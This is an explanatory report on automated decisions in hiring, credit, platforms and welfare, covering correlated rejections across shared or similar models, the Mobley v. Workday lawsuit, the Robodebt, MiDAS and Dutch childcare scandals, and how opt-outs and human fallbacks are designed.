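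Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation. The models rejected about 42% of applications on average, so independent decisions would have left about 3% with none. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, compared with a small fraction of 1% if decisions were independent. Only 42 models served more than one employer, so most of the overlap in rejections came from separate models that evaluated the same game results in similar ways. Results stayed on file for 330 days, and applicants couldn't replay the games during that time.

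The researchers then had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them, so nobody was permanently shut out. Since people don't apply for 495 jobs, the researchers also simulated applications to a plausible set of positions. Applicants needed 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. At an hour per application, exit would take 15 extra hours, and a recommendation only gets someone as far as a human recruiter.

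For comparison, they looked at an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, applicants were rejected everywhere they applied about as often as would be expected if the companies had decided independently. The contrast makes it more likely that the shared vendor caused the overlap in rejections, but doesn't prove it, because the two datasets differ in jobs, countries and methods. The pymetrics data also don't show which rejected applicants would have done the job well, so some of the 4% may have been poor candidates for every job they applied for.

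Language models raise the same problem, even when employers choose different ones. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 models from five companies rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated employers that each interviewed their top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer instead used one of the language models, picked at random, about 20% got none. More accurate models made more similar errors, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

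Sending more applications also helped less in these simulated markets when all employers used the same model. Someone who sent 30 applications was then about twice as likely to get a job as someone who sent one, compared with about seven times as likely when employers ranked people at random. The smaller gap protects people who have little time to apply, which Kim and colleagues count as an advantage, but it also makes applying elsewhere a weaker remedy for a bad decision.

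*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten models from different providers by having each choose repeatedly between two candidates for a vacancy. The study counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models preferred the rival more than half the time. If each model's preference were decided by a coin toss, the exclusion rate would be about 1%. The actual rate was 5.6% for raw models and 17.3% after the further training that turns them into useful assistants.

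Most of the increase seems to come from the models agreeing about qualifications, which is what an employer would want. The age gap is harder to defend, because the models excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones with the same skills and job histories. An older applicant who suspects bias at one firm can't assume that a firm with a different model will treat her better. The tested models were small enough to run on a single chip, and the candidates were short synthetic profiles, so the exact rates may not carry over to commercial products.

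### Does a shared model leave more people without work?

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that employers' use of the same algorithm doesn't leave more people without jobs. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will miss out whether or not the employers share an algorithm. Once the first employer has hired the top candidate, the second hires the next one on the same list, so a rejection by one employer needn't mean rejection by all. Different algorithms can also exclude strong candidates, since someone every employer ranks second may lose each job to a different person. A single algorithm might even make discrimination easier to find and fix.

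This is a strong reply to the claim that shared models cause unemployment, and it shows a limit of the five-employer example, which has no fixed number of jobs. But it still matters which ten people are excluded and for how long. A shared model that undervalues someone will probably do so again next year, while independent employers would give her a fresh chance each time. The reply is also weaker for credit. A lender can usually make one more loan if an applicant looks safe enough, so a shared model that wrongly rejects good borrowers can reduce the number of loans. Hedden and Raghavan accept that independent algorithms would lead to more acceptances if every firm took anyone above a fixed score. They consider such a rule unrealistic for jobs, but many lenders use something close to it.

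Employers may have their own reasons to avoid a shared model. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each can use its own human ranking or a more accurate algorithm available to both. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the second name on the list. With two independent rankings, it often gets its own first choice, who tends to be better. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, both firms will choose the algorithm even though they would hire better people on average if both used humans. The loss may not be large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit for it in a related model and finds no grave risk to overall welfare.

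### Mobley v. Workday

The main court case about shared hiring software is Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, filed in a federal court in California in 2023. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's products. Mobley says the company's software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*). He claims that the software has a disparate impact based on race, age and disability, meaning that it disadvantages protected groups whether or not anyone intended it to.

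Workday was not the employer in any of these cases, so the first question was whether he could sue it. In 2024 the court let the case continue on the theory that a vendor can act as the employers' agent. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported this theory and that the court wanted to avoid leaving loopholes in liability. The ruling gives an applicant who faces the same software everywhere a way to challenge it once instead of suing 100 employers.

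On 16 May 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants can choose to join. According to Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim*, the judge found that the applicants had enough in common because Mobley had alleged a "unified policy" of using Workday's recommendation system to score, sort, rank or screen them. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

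The 2026 rulings have mostly been procedural. In January, Workday argued that federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants against disparate impact, as HR Dive reported. The lawyer Heather Bussing sums up the order of 6 March as "not much, carry on" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. In June, the judge let claims under California law go ahead because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

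On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the age collective and refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday says it is a vendor and made none of the decisions. It also says that two companies built the three disputed features using different data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

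Workday's argument matters for the second step of the check. If its customers use different features in different ways, an applicant has more independent alternatives than the company's market share suggests. Workday branding on 100 application pages isn't evidence that all 100 applications were decided the same way. But applicants can't see which features an employer has switched on, and Workday also argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the people who joined the collective. A rule requiring employers to name the screening tool and say whether they used it would help applicants choose where to apply next and help courts resolve disputes like this one.

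### Platforms: what people leave behind

Online platforms differ from lenders and employers in that people can leave easily but find it hard to start again elsewhere. Ines, a hypothetical language tutor, earns €600 a week through a platform where she has 400 good reviews. On a rival platform she would start with none. Suppose she would earn €250 a week there for the first six weeks, €450 for the next six and €600 after that. Moving would cost her €3,000 in lost income.

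That is about €29 a week over the two years she expects to keep tutoring. If her current platform raised its fees or changed its ranking and this cost her €28 a week, she would still be better off staying. The weekly figure is a rough measure of how locked in she is. A tutor with three reviews would lose far less by leaving, so the platform's most experienced workers may be the least free to leave.

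Network effects also make it harder to switch social networks, because each person gets more from a service when more of the people she knows use it. She can move her photographs to another service, but she can't make her friends join her there.

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) measured how much American college students valued TikTok and Instagram, using real payments to encourage honest answers. If everyone else stayed, users wanted an average of $59 to deactivate TikTok for four weeks and $47 to deactivate Instagram. But they were willing to pay an average of $28 to have all students at their university, themselves included, deactivate TikTok, and $10 for Instagram.

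These answers are consistent because a student who leaves alone misses what her friends are doing, but if they all leave, there is less to miss. An individual right to close an account only lets her leave alone, which she would need to be paid $59 to do. The study covers one age group and one month, and older users or people who run a business through Instagram might answer differently. Still, it is good evidence that people can stay on a platform they would prefer not to exist, so a low departure rate is little indication that users are satisfied.

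A second way to judge lock-in is to measure what a platform can make people do. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) call this *Performative Power*. They consider every change that a platform could make to its system, and ask how far each would move its participants from what they would otherwise have done. Performative power is the largest average movement:

power = the maximum, over possible changes *f*, of the average distance between *z* and *z_f*

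Here *z* is a participant's behaviour or data now, and *z_f* is what it would be after the change. Suppose a delivery platform starts offering the best orders to couriers who work in the evening, and its couriers respond by working three more evening hours a week on average. The platform's power over evening hours is then at least three, and it might be higher if another change would shift those hours more.

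In the model, good outside options reduce this power, because participants won't make burdensome changes for a platform they can replace. A regulator could therefore measure this power to test whether competition is real, without first deciding which companies compete in which market. But the measure doesn't separate good steering from bad, so a warning that makes drivers slow down near schools also counts as power. A regulator also has to choose which behaviour to measure, and may need to run an experiment. Some of the same researchers have shown that such experiments are possible without the platform's help. They used a browser extension that randomly rearranged volunteers' search results and recorded their clicks.

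### Making it easier to leave

The right remedy depends on which step of the check fails. More competitors won't help Marta if they all buy the same score, and a different model won't help Ines if she can't take her reviews with her.

Where deployers share a model, Creel and Hellman suggest breaking up dominant vendors or adding some randomness. Since equally accurate models can reject different people, each employer could pick one at random. In the five-employer example, picking from five models with independent errors would reduce the expected number of good applicants rejected everywhere from 300 to about 25. The number would fall to about two if each employer used a different model, but some would happen to pick the same one. The tests on language models suggest that real models' errors overlap, so the improvement would be smaller in practice. Bone and colleagues want regulators to audit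 how closely different firms' biases match, since no firm can see this from its own data. I think it would be better to start with these audits, because they would show where randomness is worth adding.

For credit, the most useful remedy is a second source of information. Open banking rules let people share their account data with another company, so Marta could show a lender her salary instead of relying on a credit file with little in it. More than ten million people and businesses in the United Kingdom use open banking, though much of this is for payments and budgeting rather than loans.

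The right to data portability in Article 20 of the GDPR covers platforms and most other deployers. People can get the data they provided in a machine-readable format and send it to a competitor, if the deployer processes it by automated means on the basis of consent or a contract. European regulators read "provided" to include records of a person's activity, but not the company's conclusions about them, such as a credit score. It is unclear whether reviews written by customers count, and a list of contacts involves other people's data. The right is therefore weakest for the data that keeps people on a platform.

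The right to data portability has also been hard to use. *Data Portability between Online Services* (Syrmoudis, Mager and colleagues, 2021) examined 182 services and found that the promise of easy transfers was "far from being fulfilled". Large services exported more data than small ones and were better at importing it. The right is meant to help newcomers compete, but people can't move their data to a service that has no way to receive it.

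The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further for the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. They must give each user continuous, real-time access to her data, including data her activity generates. The biggest messaging services must also let users of other services exchange messages with theirs. This interoperability addresses network effects directly, because someone could leave WhatsApp and still write to friends who stay.

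Few services have used the messaging rule so far. Meta began connecting WhatsApp to two small services, BirdyChat and Haiket, in November 2025. The better-known Signal and Threema had said they would not join, citing privacy. The rule doesn't cover social networks, so it wouldn't help the students who want to leave Instagram together.

Transfers can work when the industry runs them, as in banking. Britain's Current Account Switch Service moves a customer's payments to her new bank within seven working days and redirects any that go to the old account. It has completed more than ten million switches since 2013. The customer doesn't have to download a file or check whether the new bank can read it.

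Workers' ratings could move in a similar way. Around the turn of the century, Amazon let sellers import their ratings from eBay, but stopped after eBay protested that the ratings belonged to it. Article 9 of the EU platform work directive now gives platform workers a right to take their ratings and reviews with them, free of charge, and to have the platform send them directly to another company. The directive doesn't require the new platform to display the ratings or give them any weight. The deadline for national laws has only just passed, so there is hardly any evidence yet of workers using this right.

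If the rival did count Ines's reviews and this halved her lost income, moving would cost her €1,500. Her old platform could then take only about €14 a week from her before she had reason to leave. But a rating that follows a worker everywhere could also become another credit file, and a courier with one bad year might want to start again without it. The directive lets him decide whether to transfer his rating, but this protects him only as long as new platforms don't treat a missing rating as a bad one.

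## Providing an alternative where nobody can leave: welfare

A tutor can move to another platform if she accepts the loss of income, but a welfare claimant has no other agency to turn to. If the claimant gives up, the agency saves money rather than losing a customer. The claimant needs a human alternative inside the agency, because any other kind of exit means losing the benefit.

Giving up a benefit may not free a claimant from the agency's software. Australia and Michigan both used automated systems to pursue people who had stopped claiming, sometimes years earlier. In *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*, Glenn (2017) describes a woman who received benefits for six weeks in 2010–11, until she started a full-time job. Centrelink, the Australian benefits agency, sent her a debt notice in 2016.

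### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. Its software did simple arithmetic and involved no machine learning. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the software divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly among the fortnights of the year and compared this average with the income she had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the agency invited her to prove that she had reported correctly. If she didn't prove it, the agency demanded repayment.

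Suppose Mia earns A$1,000 a fortnight in a café from July to December, then loses the job and claims benefits from January to June. The tax office has only her annual total, A$13,000. The software averages this over 26 fortnights and assigns A$500 to each, including the 13 for which she truthfully reported no earnings. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight, the software calculates an overpayment of A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in all, although she owes nothing.

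Australian law ties these benefits to what people earn in each fortnight, so an average is accurate only for people with steady earnings. Fewer than one in ten recipients had steady earnings, according to Carney (2026) in *Australian Social Services Scandals*. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia declared that a debt was invalid if the agency relied solely on averaged tax data and had no evidence that the person had earned at a constant rate.

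The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). Carney, citing the Robodebt Royal Commission, gives higher figures of 794,000 debts and 526,000 people.

The scheme has no single error rate, and the 20% that journalists and critics often quoted was the share of people who explained a discrepancy and turned out to owe nothing. Glenn, then the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, pointed out that the earlier manual checks had produced a similar share. But the department had investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year by hand and expected to pursue 783,000 in 2016–17. At 20%, the number of people who had to explain a discrepancy and owed nothing would rise from about 4,000 a year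 to about 157,000.

The 20% also leaves out people who owed something but much less than the agency claimed, and people who never replied. In five complaints that Glenn investigated, reassessment cut the total debt from about A$16,200 to about A$1,200. These five cases aren't representative, because people with badly wrong debts are more likely to complain. The department couldn't supply a better figure because it had never modelled how many debts its method would overstate.

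People who wanted to speak to a human had trouble reaching one. Until January 2017 the first letters left out the compliance helpline's number, so people rang general lines and waited. One woman, whom Glenn calls Ms H, had stopped working for a business in November 2010, but the software spread her pay over the whole year. She uploaded bank statements and her contract, but the agency asked for payslips, which she couldn't get because the business had changed hands several times. A compliance officer then wrongly decided that she had worked there all year, and a debt collector demanded A$5,874.53. When she rang again, staff sent her back to the website. The agency eventually reduced her debt to zero.

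Carney argues that the designers deliberately kept people away from officials. But more officials would not have been enough. In the scheme's first year, before the online system was ready, staff applied the same faulty rule by hand to 100,000 discrepancies, so a claimant who reached one of them was still subject to it.

Complaints and press reports about the errors multiplied at the end of 2016, and tribunal members, including Carney, repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt. Those rulings helped the people who had appealed, but the agency kept averaging everyone else's income. The department paused the system in January 2017 and resumed it after Glenn reported in April that the debts were accurate given the information available. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that a senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation, and that another had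 misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015. The government abandoned averaging only after a class action, individual court challenges and the Solicitor-General's advice in September 2019 that parts of the process didn't comply with the law.

In June 2026 the Federal Court approved A$475 million in new compensation, on top of about A$112 million from 2021. SBS reports that about 125,000 people have registered for it, which is at most 29% of those affected. The administrators expect to finish paying individually assessed claims in July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

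### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS in October 2013. It too followed fixed rules, which a federal appeals court described in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a suit by claimants against the state's contractors and officials. When an employer's records disagreed with a claim, MiDAS could spread the claimant's quarterly pay evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt did with annual income. It then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire asking, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. If they didn't answer within ten days, the system found them guilty of fraud.

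Many people never saw the questions, because the agency posted them to online accounts they had stopped checking once they found work. If the agency accused someone of wrongly receiving $1,000, she could owe that sum, a $4,000 fine and interest, and the agency could take the money from her wages and tax refunds without first going to court. Both Robodebt and MiDAS charged people for overpayments they hadn't received, but MiDAS also treated failure to answer the questions as proof of dishonesty.

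A later state review found that MiDAS had an error rate of about 85%, which meant some 34,000 false findings of fraud. People often could not reach the agency by telephone, and many learned of the accusation only when their money disappeared, after the deadline for an ordinary appeal had passed. Those who reached a judge often won. Legal aid lawyers and a university law clinic noticed the pattern in their clients' cases, and claimants and a trade union sued in 2015. The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings that year. In 2022 it agreed to a $20 million settlement in a separate class action.

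### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used machine learning, but much of the harm came from human policy. From 2013, it ran a self-learning model that scored childcare benefit applications for risk and sent the highest-scoring ones to officials for checking. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the model's use of Dutch nationality as one of its indicators was unlawful discrimination.

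Officials used the model to select people to check, then decided themselves what action to take. They followed a harsh reading of the law, which the country's highest administrative court upheld until October 2019. A parent who had received €10,000 and couldn't document €200 of her own contribution might have to repay the full €10,000. Officials also investigated whole childcare agencies and stopped payments to all the parents who used them, without first checking each family. They refused ordinary repayment plans to people they labelled as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders.

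By 2025 the government had recognised around 40,000 parents as victims. No meaningful error rate exists for the affair as a whole, for two reasons. A risk score only sets priorities for checking, so it isn't a finding that can be right or wrong. Many families also got into trouble through agency investigations that didn't involve the model.

Human officials decided these parents' cases throughout, but that helped them little. Officials asked for more documents without saying what was missing, left objections unanswered for long periods, and withheld relevant papers from the courts. A persistent lawyer, Eva González Pérez, took up the cases of parents at a single childcare agency. The National Ombudsman criticised the tax authority's treatment of them in 2017, and journalists and two members of parliament kept pressing for documents. A parliamentary inquiry published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented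 injustice") in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. A right to a human decision would have changed very little for a parent who owed €10,000 over a missing receipt, because she needed a proportionate rule and someone able to apply it.

### What happened when Indiana replaced its caseworkers

All three scandals involved accusations, but people can also lose benefits because keeping them becomes too hard. Economists and political scientists call the effort of learning about a benefit, applying for it and proving continued eligibility an administrative burden. This burden is one reason benefits go unclaimed. In Britain, official estimates suggest that about a third of the pensioner households entitled to Pension Credit, a top-up for people on low incomes, don't receive it.

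Indiana provides unusually good evidence. In 2006 the state signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM to modernise its welfare administration. Call centres and online forms replaced local caseworkers who had each looked after particular families. The new system automated processing, but state officials still made the final decisions on eligibility. It reached 12 counties in October 2007, another 27 in March 2008 and 20 more in May 2008. The state then halted the expansion because of poor performance, leaving 33 of its 92 counties with their old offices.

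Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, used the unfinished rollout as a natural experiment. They compared changes in enrolment in the 59 automated counties with changes in the others, excluding the two most populous, which were too different to be useful comparisons. They needed a comparison because a recession was raising enrolment everywhere. If, for example, enrolment rose by 20% in the other counties and by 2% in the automated ones, automation would have left enrolment in the automated counties 15% lower than it would otherwise have been, even though it grew.

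They studied food assistance (SNAP), cash assistance for families (TANF) and public health insurance (Medicaid):

| Programme | How often people must renew | Enrolment after one year | People already on all three programmes, average over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| TANF | Every 6 months, and they must report all income changes | −24% | −11.5% |
| SNAP | Every 6 to 12 months | −15% | −4.2% |
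| Medicaid | Usually every 12 months | −4% | About zero |

The last column is the best evidence that these people weren't choosing to leave. The same families faced the same call centres, yet they were much more likely to lose cash assistance than health insurance. A family that no longer wanted help would be unlikely to give up its cash and keep its Medicaid. Wu and Meyer conclude that differences in how hard it is to renew explain most of the gap between the programmes.

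Their account of the call centres shows how people dropped out. Tens of thousands of calls went unanswered, and by early 2009 nearly 283,000 documents had gone missing. Staff often treated a mistake on a form as a refusal to cooperate, and the notices didn't say what the mistake was. One woman lost her health insurance because she missed an interview while in hospital with terminal cancer, even though she had rung the call centre to explain. In the agency's figures, she would look much like someone who had found a job and no longer needed help.

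People who lost SNAP in Indiana's automated counties had earlier incomes 7.9% lower than those who left it elsewhere, and were 5.1% more likely to live in a household with a disabled member. Among new applicants, however, the burdens mostly deterred people who were better off. The argument some officials make for such burdens, that people in real need will persist, was therefore partly true of new applicants but not of people who already depended on the benefit.

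The study can't separate the effect of the software from that of badly trained staff, lost paperwork or the loss of a familiar caseworker. The Medicaid estimate is also less certain than the others, and is not statistically significant under a stricter test that accounts for similarities between neighbouring counties. But some of the damage seems to have lasted. Four years after Indiana abandoned the system, Medicaid enrolment was still 2% lower in the automated counties than in the others.

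*Program Recertification Costs* (Homonoff and Somerville, 2021) also supports the main finding. When people must attend an interview to renew SNAP, the agency assigns them a date that has nothing to do with whether they qualify. Homonoff and Somerville found that later dates, which leave less time to rebook a missed interview, cut successful renewals by 22%. Those who dropped out because of a late date were as needy as the average participant. Most soon returned, but a quarter stayed off the programme for more than a year.

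### What a fallback needs

A claimant can't wait months for a correct decision if she has no money for food, so the first requirement is that payments continue during a review. The US Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), which requires a hearing before a state cuts off welfare payments. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) similarly recommended that the agency generally not start or continue recovering a debt while someone disputes it.

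The cost of continuing to pay people during a review depends on how often the agency's suspicions are right. Suppose it suspects 1,000 people who each receive $300 a week, and a review takes six weeks. If it is wrong about 85% of them, as MiDAS was, it pays $1.53 million to people who are entitled to it and $270,000 to people who aren't. If it is wrong about only 10%, the figures are $180,000 and $1.62 million. An accurate agency therefore has a reasonable objection to continuing payment, but it can meet much of that objection by reviewing cases faster. A two-week review would reduce the $1.62 million to $540,000, and the agency can recover some of that later in instalments, whereas it can't give a tenant her home back if she is evicted because her payments stopped.

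The second requirement is an office or phone line where people can reach someone who can change their file. The Royal Commission recommended that people be able to use online, telephone and in-person services, with more face-to-face help for those who need it. The agency has to print the phone number on the decision letter, and it should publish how many calls it answers. It should also try to reach people who don't respond before it stops their payments, because a fallback that people have to request would have missed those who never saw their MiDAS questionnaire.

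Third, the agency should have to prove that someone owes money or no longer qualifies. Robodebt was much cheaper to run because it dropped this work. The department had legal powers to get payroll records from employers, but it stopped using them and told claimants to find the records themselves. The tax office asked people with simple tax affairs to keep their records for only two years, though the debts went back as far as six. It is fair to ask a new applicant for evidence about her own circumstances, since she usually has it, but much less fair to demand old payslips from someone the agency has already assessed and paid.

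The government could still use data matching. Under the old manual system, Australia found about 300,000 discrepancies a year but could investigate only about 20,000, so it presumably failed to collect some real overpayments. Software could find the discrepancies and automatically request payroll records from employers, and officials would decide the cases in which those records show a debt. This would recover less than the government hoped to recover through Robodebt, but much of that money was never owed.

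Finally, somebody outside the agency needs the power to stop the system. In Australia, claimants won at the tribunal one at a time, the Ombudsman could only make recommendations, and the department decided when to pause and resume. The Royal Commission proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. An audit would have found the problem in Michigan quickly, since a random check of 50 of MiDAS's fraud findings would probably have found about 42 to be wrong. But an auditor who can only write a report depends on the agency to act on it. The outside body should be able to stop new debts, penalties and suspensions while payments continue, because shutting down the whole system could hurt the people this power is meant to protect.

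Services Australia, the agency that now runs Centrelink, says the Australian government has accepted all 56 of the Royal Commission's recommendations, at least in principle, which leaves plenty of room to delay carrying them out.

### Welfare systems in 2025 and 2026

Another Australian case is the Targeted Compliance Framework, which suspends payments to jobseekers who miss appointments or other obligations. Many of them use a purely digital service with no human case manager. Parliament had changed the law so that officials could consider a person's circumstances before cancelling their payments, but nobody reprogrammed the system to allow this. In August 2025 the Ombudsman found that the government was running the framework unlawfully.

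Carney reports that about 30% of the people subject to the framework (194,670 of 641,135) had a payment suspended in a single quarter. Permanent cancellations were rare, at around 50 a quarter. The agency pays suspended benefits once the person complies, so its accounts may show almost no loss, but the Ombudsman warned that even a short suspension can be catastrophic for someone living below the poverty line. A deadline error put an estimated 310,000 people at risk. The law gave them 28 days to reconnect with their employment service after the first notification of a missed contact, but the software counted from the missed contact itself.

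Britain's relaxed rules on automated decisions also cover decisions about benefits. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a legal guide for London's councils, points to a protection beyond the safeguards in those rules, which is the right to object when a public body uses personal data for a public interest task. If someone objects, the body must stop using their data for that task unless it can show compelling legitimate grounds to continue. Somebody has to consider the objection, but they might look only at whether the practice is justified, without reopening the claimant's own case.

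Britain also passed a law in December 2025 that lets the Department for Work and Pensions require banks to flag accounts that seem to break the rules for certain benefits, for example because they hold too much in savings. Ministers have said a person will make any decision that follows. As in the Dutch case, much will depend on what that person does with the flag. A claimant may be holding money for a relative, which the bank's data wouldn't show. The Guardian reported in January 2025 that the department had dropped several AI prototypes, including one meant to speed up disability payments.

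The United States is about to repeat part of the Indiana experiment on a much larger scale. A law of July 2025 requires states to check many adults' eligibility for Medicaid every six months instead of every twelve, starting with renewals due from the end of 2026. Unless exempt, these adults must also show they spend 80 hours a month on work, study or similar activities. Wu and Meyer's results suggest that more frequent renewals will remove eligible people along with ineligible ones, especially where call centres are overloaded. States can keep more eligible people enrolled by renewing them automatically from payroll data they already hold, and by asking for documents only when those data don't show whether someone is eligible.

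## Designing an opt-out before the decision

An agency can restore a benefit that its software wrongly stopped, but a claimant who knows her records look odd would rather keep the software out of her case from the start. An opt-out lets her do that if she hears about it in time, can use it, gets a human decision about as soon as other people get theirs, and doesn't have her refusal held against her. A deployer can fail on any of these points and still truthfully say that it offers an opt-out, so each needs a separate check in the records.

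### Notice that comes in time

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that screens people for jobs and promotions. An employer must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before it uses such a tool. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a general notice on the careers page is enough, even if it doesn't name the position. The ten days run from the posting of that notice, so they can pass before the employer advertises the job.

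Suppose an employer posts its notice in March and advertises a job on 1 June. Someone who applies that morning and is scored that afternoon has legally been given proper notice, though she may never have seen it. The employer's records would show the fault as a very short gap between when applicants first open the notice and when the software scores them, and many applicants would have no record of opening it.

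The notice also guarantees candidates little. The city's rule, in NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), requires instructions for requesting an alternative selection process or a reasonable accommodation under other laws, "if available". But it states that employers don't have to provide an alternative process, so they can refuse a candidate's request for one. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes this as a right to "opt out", which goes further than the rule. A disabled candidate may be entitled to an accommodation under disability law, but she may have to disclose her disability before anyone has read her application.

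Researchers have found few signs of the law in use. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours searching for the bias audits that employers must also publish. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, including audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An earlier study by Wright and colleagues, which they summarise, found 13 audit reports and 13 notices.

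These counts don't prove that employers broke the law, which applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and one that weights the software's score and the interview equally could be exempt. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell an employer that ignores the law from one that the law doesn't cover. A public register would help outsiders tell the two apart, especially if employers that use screening software but think they are exempt had to file their reasons.

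The city's own checks were weak. According to DLA Piper, the State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city had found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% never reached the department responsible. The department has agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Deployers could run a similar test by having people pose as applicants and ask for a human, then counting how many requests reach somebody who can grant them.

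Employers have a reason to make notices of AI use inconspicuous, since they may fear losing applicants. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* reports a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers in which participation was about a quarter lower when people learned that AI would do the matching. Some people deterred by AI might apply if the same notice offered them a human instead, so it makes sense to announce the software and the alternative together, as California's rules require when a business offers an opt-out.

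### What silence means

Many people will see a notice and do nothing. Suppose 10,000 applicants are asked whether software or a human should decide their case, 6,000 don't answer, and the other 4,000 split evenly. Staff would decide 2,000 cases if software is the default and 8,000 if human review is. At 20 minutes a case, that is about 667 hours of work with software as the default and 2,667 with human review.

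People's preferences are the same in both cases, so a 20% opt-out rate doesn't show that the other 80% like the software. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) makes a related point about recruitment platforms, where click and application rates depend on both what people want and what the interface shows them. A deployer should therefore record silence separately from acceptance.

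It can also avoid the problem by asking everyone to choose. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, report a test of this by a recruitment firm that hires call centre staff in the Philippines. The firm randomly assigned 67,056 applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Almost 98% of the 13,396 applications in the choice group led to a choice, and 78% of those choices were for the AI.

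That is probably the best uptake figure for an AI interview so far, but it is easy to misread. The firm told applicants that a human recruiter would review every interview and make the hiring decision, so they were choosing only who would ask the questions. If someone didn't choose in time, the AI agent rang, explained how it worked and then asked which interviewer they wanted. The firm did this because most applicants had already met human recruiters and none had met the AI, but the call may also have swayed them towards the AI. At walk-in centres, where recruiters put the question themselves, 69% chose the AI, compared with 82% of remote applicants, though the two groups may differ in other ways too.

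Dislike of AI explains only some of the choices. Among applicants who answered a later survey, 65% of those who expected AI to affect them badly at work had chosen the AI interviewer, compared with 77% of those who expected it to help them. Only 14% of the people invited completed the survey.

*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) asked jobseekers to choose between hypothetical hiring processes. Human involvement affected their choices about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. This gives designers a rough idea of how much accuracy people say they would give up to have a human involved. The finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the Philippine result, since those applicants were getting a human decision whichever interviewer they picked.

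Some people realize they object only after the process has started. About 5% of the AI-led interviews in the Philippines ended because the applicant was unwilling to talk to an AI. An opt-out that closes when the interview begins would miss these people, and the employer's records might list them as having lost interest in the job. The firm could offer them a human interview on the spot.

Applicants also chose without knowing how the type of interviewer affected their chances of a job offer. Of those assigned to the AI, 9.7% received an offer, compared with 8.7% of those assigned to a human. Nobody could have told them this beforehand, and more of the firm's recruiters had expected the AI to lower offer rates than to raise them. A firm that has such figures should show them next to the question asking applicants which interviewer they want.

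Asking everyone whether they want to opt out works well when they are already filling in a form. But people may never see the question, as happened with MiDAS, so if someone doesn't answer, the agency should send their case to a human before stopping a benefit.

### How Meta's apps forgot their users' choice

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to let users opt out of profiling, by offering at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on it. A service is "very large" if about 10% or more of the EU's population uses it each month. ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit joined this group in August 2026, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*. A social media feed without profiling needs no staff, since it can show posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. Article 27(3) adds that users must be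 able to change their choice directly and easily, but neither article makes the version without profiling the default.

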